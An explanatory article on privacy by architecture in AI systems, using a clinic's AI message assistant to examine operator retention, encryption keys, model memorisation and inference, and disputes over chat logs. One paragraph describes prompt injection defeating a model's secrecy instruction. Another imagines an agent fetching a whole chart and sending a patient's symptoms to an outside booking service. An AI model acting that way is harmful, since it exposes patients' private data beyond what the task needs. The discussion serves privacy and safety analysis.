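# Privacy by architecture in AI systems and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

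## How AI systems handle personal data

Personal data is information that someone could tie to a particular person, such as a name, a diagnosis or a message to a doctor. It enters AI systems when developers train models on large collections of text, some of it about real people, and when users put personal details into their requests to the finished model. Many organisations that use AI own neither the model nor the computers it runs on. They send their requests over the internet to an operator, which runs the AI service and controls its servers, and the operator's machines receive whatever those requests contain. Privacy by architecture means building a system so that a given misuse of the data is impossible or very difficult, even for the operator, instead of relying on the operator's promise not to misuse it.

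The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidelines for others to adopt. In January 2023 it released the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and NIST is now revising version 1.0. Since autumn 2026 NIST's new documents have used "SI" instead of "AI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Researchers usually keep the new term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order applies it to whatever federal law already defines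 as AI, so an ordinary drafting tool counts. Older documents keep their wording, and statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI", as the attorney Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* (2026). The mixture can be confusing, since a NIST bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), applies the new term to a workshop held in May, four months before the order.

### One message through a clinic's assistant

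In some clinics, patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and an AI assistant summarises each message and drafts a reply, which a doctor edits and sends. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that portals are available in nearly 90% of US health systems and that several large systems have begun to draft replies with AI. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of such drafts. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic's records software, and clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it.

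A Dutch university hospital ran one of the better-documented trials over 16 weeks in 2024. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started from the draft 58% of the time and saved no significant time by doing so. For privacy, the useful part of the paper is its description of the technical setup, which the imaginary clinic can borrow.

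Suppose a patient writes that her new tablets make her sick in the mornings and asks to move Thursday's appointment. The portal saves her message in her medical record, where clinic staff can read it. The company that supplies the records software can also read it if it hosts the records. The software then sends the model's operator a request that contains more than her message. In the Dutch trial, each request combined the patient's message with instructions and selected parts of the chart, such as the patient's name, age, allergies, medication list and future appointments.

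The request travels encrypted to the operator's servers, which decrypt it, run the model and return a draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that decrypted messages stayed within the hospital's own infrastructure, inaccessible to third parties. This is hard to reconcile with their account that the drafts came from GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, since a model of this kind ordinarily needs readable text. The statement probably refers to the contracts and settings, which mattered because the hospital had human review by Microsoft switched off.

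The data an operator keeps after an AI system replies depends on the operator's defaults. OpenAI publishes its defaults for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. By default, OpenAI logs requests to detect abuse. The logs may contain the prompt, the reply and labels that automatic classifiers attach to them. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, subject to OpenAI's approval.

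Stored memory has separate retention periods. If the clinic wants its assistant to recall earlier exchanges with the same patient, the operator may have to store them. One OpenAI interface keeps conversations until the customer deletes them. Its older Assistants interface keeps data indefinitely unless the customer deletes it, in which case it leaves the servers 30 days later. A temporary cache, used to avoid reprocessing the same text, may hold an encrypted form of the request for up to 24 hours. A programmer at the clinic's supplier may therefore determine how long the patient's message is kept by choosing one interface over another, perhaps without anyone at the clinic noticing.

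When Microsoft's automatic systems flag possible misuse, Microsoft may capture a sample of the prompts and replies, which a human reviewer can then read. A message about an overdose or an injury to a child could plausibly trigger a flag. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to turn off this storage and review, though Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's strictest standard setting, the company keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, with some exceptions. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it retains any image that its classifier flags as such for manual review. If the classifier wrongly flagged a parent's photograph of a child's rash, a reviewer would see it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw particular models from Zero Data Retention for particular customers,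 after written notice. In one version of this arrangement, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. A clinic that has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum may continue to send patient data under these terms. The addendum permits the processing of health data but does not guarantee that OpenAI keeps none of it.

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data, such as the patient's message, unless the customer opts in. The customer here is the clinic, so the patient has no direct say in that choice. While a copy of the message remains in the logs, OpenAI's policy is what keeps it out of the training data.

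Finally, the system's output, a draft reply, goes to the doctor, and the edited reply goes to the patient. Both may stay in the record, where the software can retrieve them for the next request. An assistant that uses outside tools may also send parts of the message to other companies.

A hospital can also run an AI system without an outside operator. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 physicians in which a Brussels hospital ran an assistant built on the model Qwen3-235B on its own premises. The stages of data handling are much the same, but the hospital is the operator and sets every retention period.

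### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. Encryption in transit protects a message as it crosses the network, and the receiving server has the key because it has to read the request. Encryption at rest protects stored copies, so a thief who steals only an encrypted disk cannot read it. But if the operator holds the key, the operator can read the disk, and so can any employee with the right permissions. If only the customer, such as a clinic, holds the key, the operator stores data it cannot read. The word "encrypted" in a privacy notice can describe either arrangement, so the notice also needs to name the keyholder.

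OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a scheme for detecting misuse without giving OpenAI's personnel access to customers' content. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, for instance when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards or spreads the work over several accounts. A system that retains nothing between requests cannot detect such patterns, so some recent deployments of the most capable models have required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content. Under Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's personnel do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI an alert that includes a category and a severity but not the text.

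Customer-held keys protect the stored copies from OpenAI's staff, but they don't control what happens to the text while a program is using it. The scanning software presumably has to work on readable text at some point, as the model does, and the customer still has to trust that nothing except the alert gets out.

### Four parties a protection may have to hold against

A safeguard's effectiveness depends on whom it is meant to stop. Outside attackers, the most familiar threat, break into servers or steal passwords. Encryption and keeping less data both help against them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the alcohol-delivery company Drizly. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) interprets that case as making limits on data collection and retention a baseline security requirement.

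The operator's staff can read personal data without breaking into the system. An engineer with access to the logs might look up a neighbour, and a reviewer might read a patient's message as part of the job. Access permissions and audit trails restrain employees, but encrypting the data with a key that no employee holds restrains them more.

Permissions that restrict an operator's staff offer little protection against the operator itself, because management writes them. A company may change its terms, get a new owner or find a profitable use for data it already has. Hahn and Alva cite two Federal Trade Commission matters of this kind. One concerned General Motors' use and disclosure of sensitive data from its connected services. The other concerned Amazon's Alexa, where the issues included deletion requests and the use of recordings to train models.

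Courts and governments can compel an operator to keep or disclose data even if it has promised not to. OpenAI limits log retention to 30 days unless the law requires longer, and a similar exception applies to one of its arrangements that otherwise rules out human review. An operator with no copy of the data, or with a copy it cannot decrypt, has much less to hand over. The patient is still somewhat exposed because a court can seek the whole record from the clinic.

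A measure can protect data from one of these parties but not from another. Disk encryption with a key the operator holds stops a burglar from reading the data, but the operator can still read all of it. The Brussels arrangement removes the outside company, but the hospital's administrators and the Belgian courts could still gain access.

### Memorisation, deduction and context-crossing

Everything said so far about the patient's message would also apply to an email on any company's server. Hahn and Alva argue that the established principles of privacy law apply to AI unchanged, but that AI changes where and how to build them in. Three features of AI systems cause much of the difficulty.

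Language models can memorise parts of their training data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of a text well. Those numbers mostly capture general information, such as grammar or the usual dose of a common drug. But the right prompt can make the model reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared many times in the training data, and sometimes even if it appeared only rarely. If an operator trained a model on the clinic's messages, a stranger who typed the opening of the patient's sentence might receive the rest of it, with her name. The stranger would need only permission to ask the model questions, not a stolen password. Deleting the original message afterwards would not help, because the model has no separate entry for it that an engineer could erase. The risk arises only for data used in training, so a promise not to train removes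 it for as long as the operator keeps the promise.

A model can deduce facts about the patient without being trained on her data. She mentioned morning sickness and blamed her tablets. If her medication list also includes folic acid, which doctors commonly recommend in pregnancy, a model that sees both may draft a reply that refers to her pregnancy. She never told the clinic she was pregnant. She may not know, or she may not be pregnant. Rules about collection govern what the clinic asks for, but they do little to control what software infers from harmless details. Hahn and Alva report that the European Data Protection Supervisor stresses human oversight of a model's inferences, and that Australia's privacy regulator applies the same obligations to an AI system's outputs as to its inputs. In the clinic, the doctor can delete the remark before the patient reads it, but the draft may already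 be in the operator's log.

Context-crossing, in which information shared in one setting reaches another, is mainly a risk of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a web browser. A patient may not want her employer or insurer to know what she tells her doctor. If her clinic lets an agent reschedule appointments by itself, the agent might open her entire chart to move a visit, then include the reason for the change in a message to an outside booking service. The agent would have permission for each step, but her symptoms would still reach a company she has never heard of. Hahn and Alva worry most about agents that fetch more than the task requires and act before the user understands what has happened. Their commentary on what regulators say gives no figures on how often agents do this, so it is better evidence for the concern than for any estimate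 of how common the problem is. The UK's Information Commissioner treats the choice of which databases an agent can reach as fundamental to data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than a task needs.

Retention settings stop applying when data passes to another company. When a model on OpenAI's API calls a tool that another company runs, that company's retention policy governs whatever the model sends. OpenAI's agreement for health data does not cover live web search. Even if the clinic has Zero Data Retention in force with its operator, a booking service could still keep the patient's symptoms in its records.

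## What privacy by architecture means

Zero Data Retention governs what an operator does with a patient's message after receiving it. A clinic could also prevent the operator from learning whose message it is, or from receiving it at all. *Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) distinguishes these two approaches. Under privacy by policy, a company tells people what it will do with their data and gives them a choice about it. Under privacy by architecture, a company collects as little identifiable data as it can, anonymizes data where possible, and leaves storage and processing on the user's device.

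Two design choices largely decide which approach a system follows. *Designing for Privacy* (Kafura, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists them as network centricity and identifiability. Network centricity is how much a system depends on a central server. A phone can work out its own position and keep it on the device, or report it to a server, whose owner may share it. Identifiability is how much the system reveals about who someone is. An online pharmacy needs to know that a customer has a prescription, which she could in principle prove without giving her name.

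Spiekermann and Cranor arranged systems in four stages, from those that fully identify people to those that keep them completely anonymous. In Hoepman's summary of the scheme (*Privacy Design Strategies*, 2012), the two lowest stages require privacy by policy, and systems reach the two highest through privacy by architecture. If the operator files the patient's messages under her name, the system is at the lowest stage. If the operator receives a question about morning sickness with nothing to connect it to her or to her earlier questions, the system is at the highest. If a code replaces her name, the system is in between, and its place depends on how much work it would take to connect the code to her.

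Spiekermann and Cranor treated privacy by architecture and privacy by policy as alternatives. In their view, a company that does not choose architecture has to rely on notice and choice. Hoepman reads them as also saying that a system that processes no sensitive data needs no policy. He calls his own view "less binary". He holds that an architecture hardly ever guarantees full privacy and that a policy alone does not guarantee enough. In the clinic, for example, a doctor has to know which patient she is answering, so the medical record can't be anonymous, however little data the model's operator receives.

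### A working test

The four stages describe how identifiable people are in the data. A clinic choosing a supplier also needs to know how easily the supplier could undo a protection. A simple test is whether the supplier could do so without rebuilding the system or being noticed. If it could, the protection is privacy by policy, even if the supplier sincerely intends to keep it in place.

Rebuilding means changing the structure, for instance by moving the processing to another machine or obtaining a key that someone else holds. Editing a setting, a permission or the terms of service does not count. Being noticed means that someone outside the operator, such as the clinic or an independent researcher, could detect the change without the operator's help.

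Both halves of the test have precedents in a report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014). They value architecture partly because it contains the "hardest-to-change design decisions". They also distinguish three kinds of trust. With blind trust, people hand over data and can't check what happens to it. With verifiable trust, they can check afterwards, perhaps through spot checks, whether the recipient cheated. With verified trust, cryptography guarantees the result, so people technically don't need to trust the recipient.

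Zero Data Retention fails the test because the clinic can't tell a server that erases each message after replying from one that keeps a copy. OpenAI has to give written notice before it withdraws a model from the arrangement, but that notice is also a promise. The contract still matters because it gives the clinic grounds to sue if it finds out that OpenAI kept copies.

The test is imprecise because "rebuilding" can mean anything from a year's work to an overnight software update. An operator that writes its own software and releases new versions every week can change its system's structure fairly easily. For such an operator, the chance of being noticed may be the more important half of the test. A new owner who rebuilds the system can start collecting future messages, but cannot recover earlier ones that the company never received.

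### Four neighbouring ideas

Privacy by Design is a broader idea than privacy by architecture. Ann Cavoukian, a former information and privacy commissioner of Ontario, coined the term for building privacy into a system from the earliest stage. The *Guide to Privacy by Design*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists her seven principles, including prevention instead of remedy, privacy as the default setting, and "full functionality", the claim that a system can protect privacy without sacrificing other goals. Danezis and colleagues point out that the principles describe a good system but don't specify which measures engineers should take.

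*The Challenges of Privacy by Design* (Spiekermann, 2012) defines Privacy by Design as an engineering and management approach that reduces privacy risks through technical and governance controls. A company could therefore pursue it with risk assessments, staff training and a clear notice, and still be able to read all of its users' data. The blog post *Privacy by Design is reformist* argues that companies that amass data can use such a vague term to justify exploitative practices.

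Spiekermann ranks the options. She prefers systems that run on the user's side and involve the service provider as little as possible. Where that isn't feasible, often for business reasons, she would use technical defaults such as automatic erasure, and clear notices only where those won't work either. Only her first preference clearly passes the working test. *Privacy by Design* (2014), a position paper on software engineering, likewise argues that engineers should settle privacy at the level of architecture. The architecture then determines what they need from privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques for using data while limiting what anyone learns about individuals.

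Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a version of this idea a legal duty. It requires organisations that control personal data to implement data protection principles "by design and by default", through technical and organisational measures. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis of the article, traces the duty to a belief that the structure of an information system can shape behaviour more effectively than laws or contracts alone.

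Article 25 doesn't require structural measures, though. Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, write that compliance can mean either continuing with existing procedures or developing many new architectural solutions. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Rubinstein objects that the article contains very few examples of suitable measures other than pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), which he considers a poor choice. A clinic therefore learns little about whether a company could read its patients' messages from the company's statement that it complies with Article 25.

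Security overlaps with privacy by architecture but has different aims. Security engineers try to ensure confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). An operator could achieve all three and still mine the patient's messages for advertising, because it has authorised its own staff to read them. Danezis and colleagues add three goals for privacy. Unlinkability keeps data from different settings apart, transparency lets people find out what happens to their data, and intervenability lets them correct or stop it. Spiekermann treats security as one of several means to privacy.

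The closest concept to privacy by architecture is hard privacy, which privacy engineers contrast with soft privacy. Rubinstein explains that hard privacy means trusting third parties as little as possible, so engineers minimise what people disclose and use cryptography to keep it that way. Soft privacy assumes that people will lose control of their data and must place some trust in whoever receives it, so engineers build tools that help them make good decisions about sharing, such as cookie managers and privacy dashboards. He finds both in the GDPR, whose principle of data minimisation calls for hard measures while its rights for individuals call for soft ones. The working test is slightly broader than hard privacy because it also admits systems in which the user has to trust the operator but outsiders could detect cheating.

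### Eight design strategies

Hoepman derived eight strategies from data protection law to help engineers at the start of a project, when they have principles but no design. Danezis, Hoepman and colleagues adopted them in the ENISA report. Hoepman calls Minimise, Hide, Separate and Aggregate data-oriented and says they roughly correspond to privacy by architecture. Inform, Control, Enforce and Demonstrate are process-oriented and more or less cover privacy by policy. The working test often doesn't match his division, because an engineer can implement the same strategy through a setting or through the structure of the system.

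| Strategy | Aim | Fails the test if | Passes the test if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | The operator receives the whole chart and chooses not to log it | The clinic's software leaves the chart out of the request |
| Hide | Keep personal data out of plain view | The operator holds the key to the encrypted data | Only the clinic holds the key |
| Separate | Process data in separate compartments, locally where possible | One operator runs both databases and can join them | Independent organisations hold the parts |
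| Aggregate | Use the least detail that is still useful | The operator calculates totals and keeps the individual records | The clinic sends only totals for large groups |
| Inform | Tell people what happens to their data | The only measure is a notice | No notice can pass by itself |
| Control | Give people a say over their data | The operator runs the settings page and decides what its buttons do | The patient holds the key, as in end-to-end encryption |
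| Enforce | Adopt a lawful privacy policy and enforce it | The operator's management can change the permissions | Someone outside the operator controls the permissions |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | The operator writes and keeps the only logs | Outsiders can check the evidence for themselves |

What the data-oriented strategies achieve depends mostly on who withholds the data. The operator can't use a chart that the clinic left out of the request, but it can start using one that it received and chose to ignore. The Hide strategy has to specify whom the data is hidden from, which Danezis and colleagues say depends on the context. The Separate strategy works only while the organisations holding the parts don't collude, an assumption they call distributed trust.

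With end-to-end encryption, only the people at either end of a conversation hold the keys. Danezis and colleagues list it under Control, one of the process-oriented strategies, which is surprising for such a strongly structural measure. End-to-end encryption is also hard to apply to the clinic's assistant, because an ordinary model needs readable text.

### Six measures at the clinic

Encrypting the patient's stored messages fails the test if the operator holds the key, because the operator could then read them without rebuilding anything and without anyone outside seeing it.

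A setting that deletes messages after 30 days also fails, because an engineer could change 30 to 300 and the clinic would have no way to tell. But once a message has been deleted, the deletion is hard to reverse. If the operator has erased a message from March and no copy survives in a backup, a company that buys the operator in June can't read it, and a court can't obtain it from the operator.

Staff access controls fail too, because the operator's own managers grant the permissions. Hoepman places access control under Enforce and explicitly excludes it from Separate, because it restricts who can reach the data but doesn't separate the data itself.

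Removing names is harder to judge. If the operator removes them from its own logs, it has already received them and can stop removing them at any time. If the clinic's software removes the name before sending the request and puts it back into the draft, the operator would have to identify the patient from the rest of the request. That may not be difficult, because her age, allergies, medication list and Thursday appointment could together match only one person.

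The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, offer three criteria for deciding whether data is anonymous. Roughly, No Record Isolation means that nobody can pick out one person's record, No Linkage means that nobody can connect it to other data about that person, and No Inference means that nobody can deduce further facts about that person from it. Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous. The EDPB warns that re-identification is generally more likely to succeed with detailed records of individuals, and a medical chart is such a record.

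The EDPB also accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In one of its examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. When a company processes data on a customer's behalf, however, the customer's perspective determines whether the data is personal. The clinic knows who its patient is, so her message would remain personal data for an operator acting on the clinic's instructions, even if the operator could not discover her name. The working test concerns only what the operator can do, so a measure can pass it without changing the operator's legal duties.

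Telling the model in its prompt to keep patients' details secret is the weakest of the six measures. Whoever writes the prompt can delete the instruction, and the operator receives the details anyway. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, especially under prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a message that the model mistakes for a new instruction. The prompt may reduce accidental disclosures, but it doesn't reliably stop someone who is trying to get the information.

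Running the model on the clinic's own computer, as the Brussels hospital did, keeps the message away from any outside operator. A software supplier that can install updates remotely might still add a feature that sends data back, though the clinic's network staff might spot the traffic. The patient gains less than the clinic, because she doesn't control the computer and still has to trust the clinic. Spiekermann and Cranor prefer processing on the user's side, meaning on equipment that the user controls. Kafura's slides also separate a person's own device from the systems of the organisation that receives her data, which here is the clinic.

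These results can be ranked from weakest to strongest protection. The secrecy prompt is weakest, followed by settings and permissions, which an operator can quietly change. Removing names at the clinic is stronger, because the operator would have to work out who the patient is. Keeping the message in the building is strongest, because the operator never receives it. This ranking assumes that the patient fears the outside operator. If her former husband works at the clinic's front desk, strict access controls on her record would help her more than a local model.

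### Hahn and Alva's broader usage

Hahn and Alva apply "privacy by architecture" to AI in a looser sense. They compare using an AI system to delegating a task, because the user doesn't control or observe each step. They conclude that companies should build privacy, transparency and user control into the system. They also draw three requirements from what regulators have said and done.

The first requirement is that purpose limits be technically enforced. A stated purpose such as "assist the user" can come to permit nearly anything, so Hahn and Alva want developers to restrict which tools an agent can call, which data and memories it can use, whether data can move between contexts, and whether anyone can use the outputs for training. Some of these limits can pass the working test. If the clinic's calendar system gives an agent only appointment times, the model's operator can't widen that access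 on its own. A rule against training on outputs fails that test if the operator alone applies it, because the operator can switch it off.

Accountable deployment means that an organisation remains responsible for personal data whether it builds an AI system, buys one or connects one to its other software. Before release, it should test whether an agent opens data outside its task, keeps information unnecessarily or can be manipulated by prompt injection. After release, it should be able to reconstruct which data the agent used, which tools it called and why. Hahn and Alva cite a Federal Trade Commission settlement that requires testing before the pharmacy chain Rite Aid deploys AI for high-risk uses. Such tests can uncover unintended faults, but they don't prevent an operator from changing the system after it passes.

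Hahn and Alva propose replacing part of what privacy notices do with user controls that people see as they use the product. An agent would ask for confirmation before it sends a message or discloses information, and a "permission receipt" would list the data it had used for a task. A memory dashboard would show what the system remembers about a user and let them edit or delete it. The clinic's patient might find an entry about her new tablets and remove it.

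The dashboard fails the strict test because the operator controls both the screen and the stored memory. The operator could remove the entry from the screen but keep it on the server, and the patient would see no difference. A permission receipt has the same weakness, because the operator writes the record of its own conduct. Confirmations do a little better, because if an agent contacted a booking service without asking, the patient might hear about it from the service.

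Online advertising is a precedent for companies' interest in such tools. *Regulating Privacy by Design*, a legal article written around 2011, reports that many popular internet firms strongly supported preference managers and opt-outs, which gave users more notice and choice without disrupting the business. Researchers at Stanford and New York University had proposed a more structural alternative called Adnostic, in which the user's browser would track her interests and choose a suitable advertisement from a selection without revealing its choice to the advertising network. Companies could still have targeted their advertisements, but none had adopted the system when the article was written. Hahn and Alva expect AI companies to have better incentives because privacy features can make an AI product more attractive to buyers, but they offer no sales figures or other evidence for this.

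The broader usage covers harms that the strict test misses. An assistant could run entirely on the clinic's computer, beyond any outside company's reach, and still store a mistaken inference that a patient is pregnant. A memory dashboard would let her find and delete the mistake. Discussing Control, Hoepman similarly notes that people with direct control over their data are more likely to correct errors in it. When an operator is honest but careless, a dashboard may well prevent more harm than an encryption key the operator can't access. But under the broader usage, a supplier can truthfully advertise "privacy by architecture" because it offers a dashboard, so a clinic still has to ask whether the supplier can read its patients' messages.

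## The argument for structure over promises

A clinic whose supplier has promised in writing not to misuse patients' messages may wonder why it should also care whether the supplier could. The argument for privacy by architecture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator can break or change a promise about personal data, and a court or government can override it.
2. An operator whose system never holds the data in readable form cannot disclose it.
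3. So where disclosure would do serious harm, it is better to remove the operator's ability to disclose the data than to forbid disclosure.

The conclusion also depends on the structure's drawbacks being smaller than the harm it prevents. Most objections to the argument are about those drawbacks.

### How promises fail

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI gave no assurance that it would. On 13 May, Wang (2025) issued an order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* requiring OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete,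 even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

Brad Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and any API customer without Zero Data Retention. This would have included a clinic on the default API settings. OpenAI would normally have deleted the patient's message after 30 days, but the order required it to keep the message indefinitely, in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI did not break its promise, because its 30-day limit had an exception for legal duties. The digital rights group EFF objected that the order disregarded the privacy rights of millions of users.

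The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It could therefore still hold a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025 after erasing an identical one from France.

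The publishers also wanted chats from the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he noted that users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily. He also accepted that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the chats protected users well enough. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The copyright question was still undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York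 Times*.

The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), alleged in a July motion for sanctions that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say more than a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it. Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users' deletions went through despite the order. The users had no way to find out, and even the court had trouble establishing what happened.

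A company can also change a promise openly. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, asked consumer users to let the company train its Claude models on their chats. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published by a law firm, warned that training was the default and that users who objected had to opt out.

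The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats and excluded commercial customers, so the clinic's own assistant would have kept its old terms. But suppose a doctor had once pasted a patient's message into her personal Claude account. If she left training switched on and resumed that chat in November, the new terms would have covered it, even though the patient, unlike the doctor, had been given no notice or choice.

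The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, accuses Amazon of misleading users of its voice assistant, Alexa, and breaking its promises to them. Until mid-2019, when a user selected "delete recording", the play button and the text both disappeared. Amazon deleted the audio but kept a written transcript elsewhere, which it could use to improve its products. For about a year, 30,000 employees could access users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need to, which broke Amazon's own access rules.

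Some of the alleged failures look more like poor engineering than a decision to deceive. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that copies of users' location data remained in secondary storage after deletion requests. It marked the problem as corrected that October, learned in April 2019 that it was not, and took action in September 2019. It kept finding more errors until early 2022. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled the case, so no court tested these allegations at trial.

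The three cases show that promises can fail in different ways, but they don't show how often. They became public through a lawsuit, a company announcement and a government investigation, so a breach that nobody noticed would not be among them. A promise also has to hold for as long as the operator has the data, so longer storage gives it more time to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a promise has a 2% chance of failing in any year. The chance that it fails while the operator holds a given message is about 0.2% if the message is kept for 30 days and nearly 10% if it is kept for five years.

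### What an operator without the data cannot disclose

The preservation order is also some evidence for the second premise. Lightcap wrote that it did not affect API customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt because the court clarified at a hearing that the order excluded it. That exemption depended on the judge's decision, whereas no order could have made OpenAI preserve prompts it had already discarded.

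Zero Data Retention is still a promise under the working test, and OpenAI's servers process each request in readable form while answering it. A different court order, requiring OpenAI to start recording one customer's requests, might have captured that text. If the operator never had readable text, a court would have to make it rebuild the system before it could record any.

The second premise is close to true by definition, so the hard part is finding a real system that fits it. Companies have sometimes made false claims about their encryption. Even an operator that can't read a message may see which clinic sent it, when, and how long it was.

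Forbidding disclosure relies largely on the threat of punishment afterwards. Punishment can't make a patient's diagnosis secret again, and it can be small. The FTC announced a $25 million civil penalty for Amazon and a ban on improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. Going by the annual revenue in the complaint, Amazon took in that much about every 35 minutes. The penalty came to less than 25 cents for each of the well over 100 million Echo speakers it had sold. Regulators may also never discover a breach. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) describes data protection authorities as traditionally underfunded and "outgunned", which is one reason people turned to technical protections.

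### The operator can update the structure

Whoever designs a system can usually redesign it. Some Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let them carry out requests without first sending the audio to Amazon. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that it worked on only three models, and only in English in the US. On 14 March 2025 Amazon told the people who used the setting by email that it was ending. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that from 28 March Amazon's servers would process all recordings, because new generative AI features relied on that processing. Customers could still choose not to have Amazon save their recordings, but this in effect replaced a structural protection with a promise.

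The setting did protect people while it lasted. After 28 March, Amazon could not go back and retrieve earlier recordings that had never left someone's kitchen. It would also have struggled to make the change secretly, because a researcher watching the speaker's network traffic could have seen the audio going out. Structure is harder to undo when the clinic or another outsider controls part of it.

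None of this obliges an operator to keep offering a protection. Echo owners who disliked the change could stop using the speaker, but they could not go on using it under the old arrangement.

### Accuracy and money

Protection can make a system less useful or more expensive. Amazon gave up local processing to offer features that needed its cloud. Anthropic wanted users' chats because it expected them to improve its models' coding and reasoning and help it detect abuse. Researchers have measured how much some methods of protecting people in training data reduce a model's accuracy. In the clinic, leaving the medication list out of the request keeps it from the operator, but then the model can't check whether nausea is a known side effect of the patient's new tablets.

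Much of the data that companies keep is less useful than this. The US Department of Justice argued that Amazon needed a child's recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that it did not have to keep recordings forever to improve Alexa.

Keeping data can be expensive, though the expense may not appear until somebody sues. MLex reports that OpenAI cited hundreds of hours and millions of dollars spent on providing evidence in the copyright cases. An AI tool made over 19 billion redactions in the 20 million chats, or nearly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI later produced a version with fewer redactions. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger says that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a little unfair, since many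 users want to find their old chats, but the criticism applies better to keeping chats that nobody will open again.

### Detecting misuse without reading requests

An operator that can't read requests can't easily tell that someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes two companies' responses to this problem in August 2026. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30-day retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, a scheme for detecting misuse without showing its staff the text.

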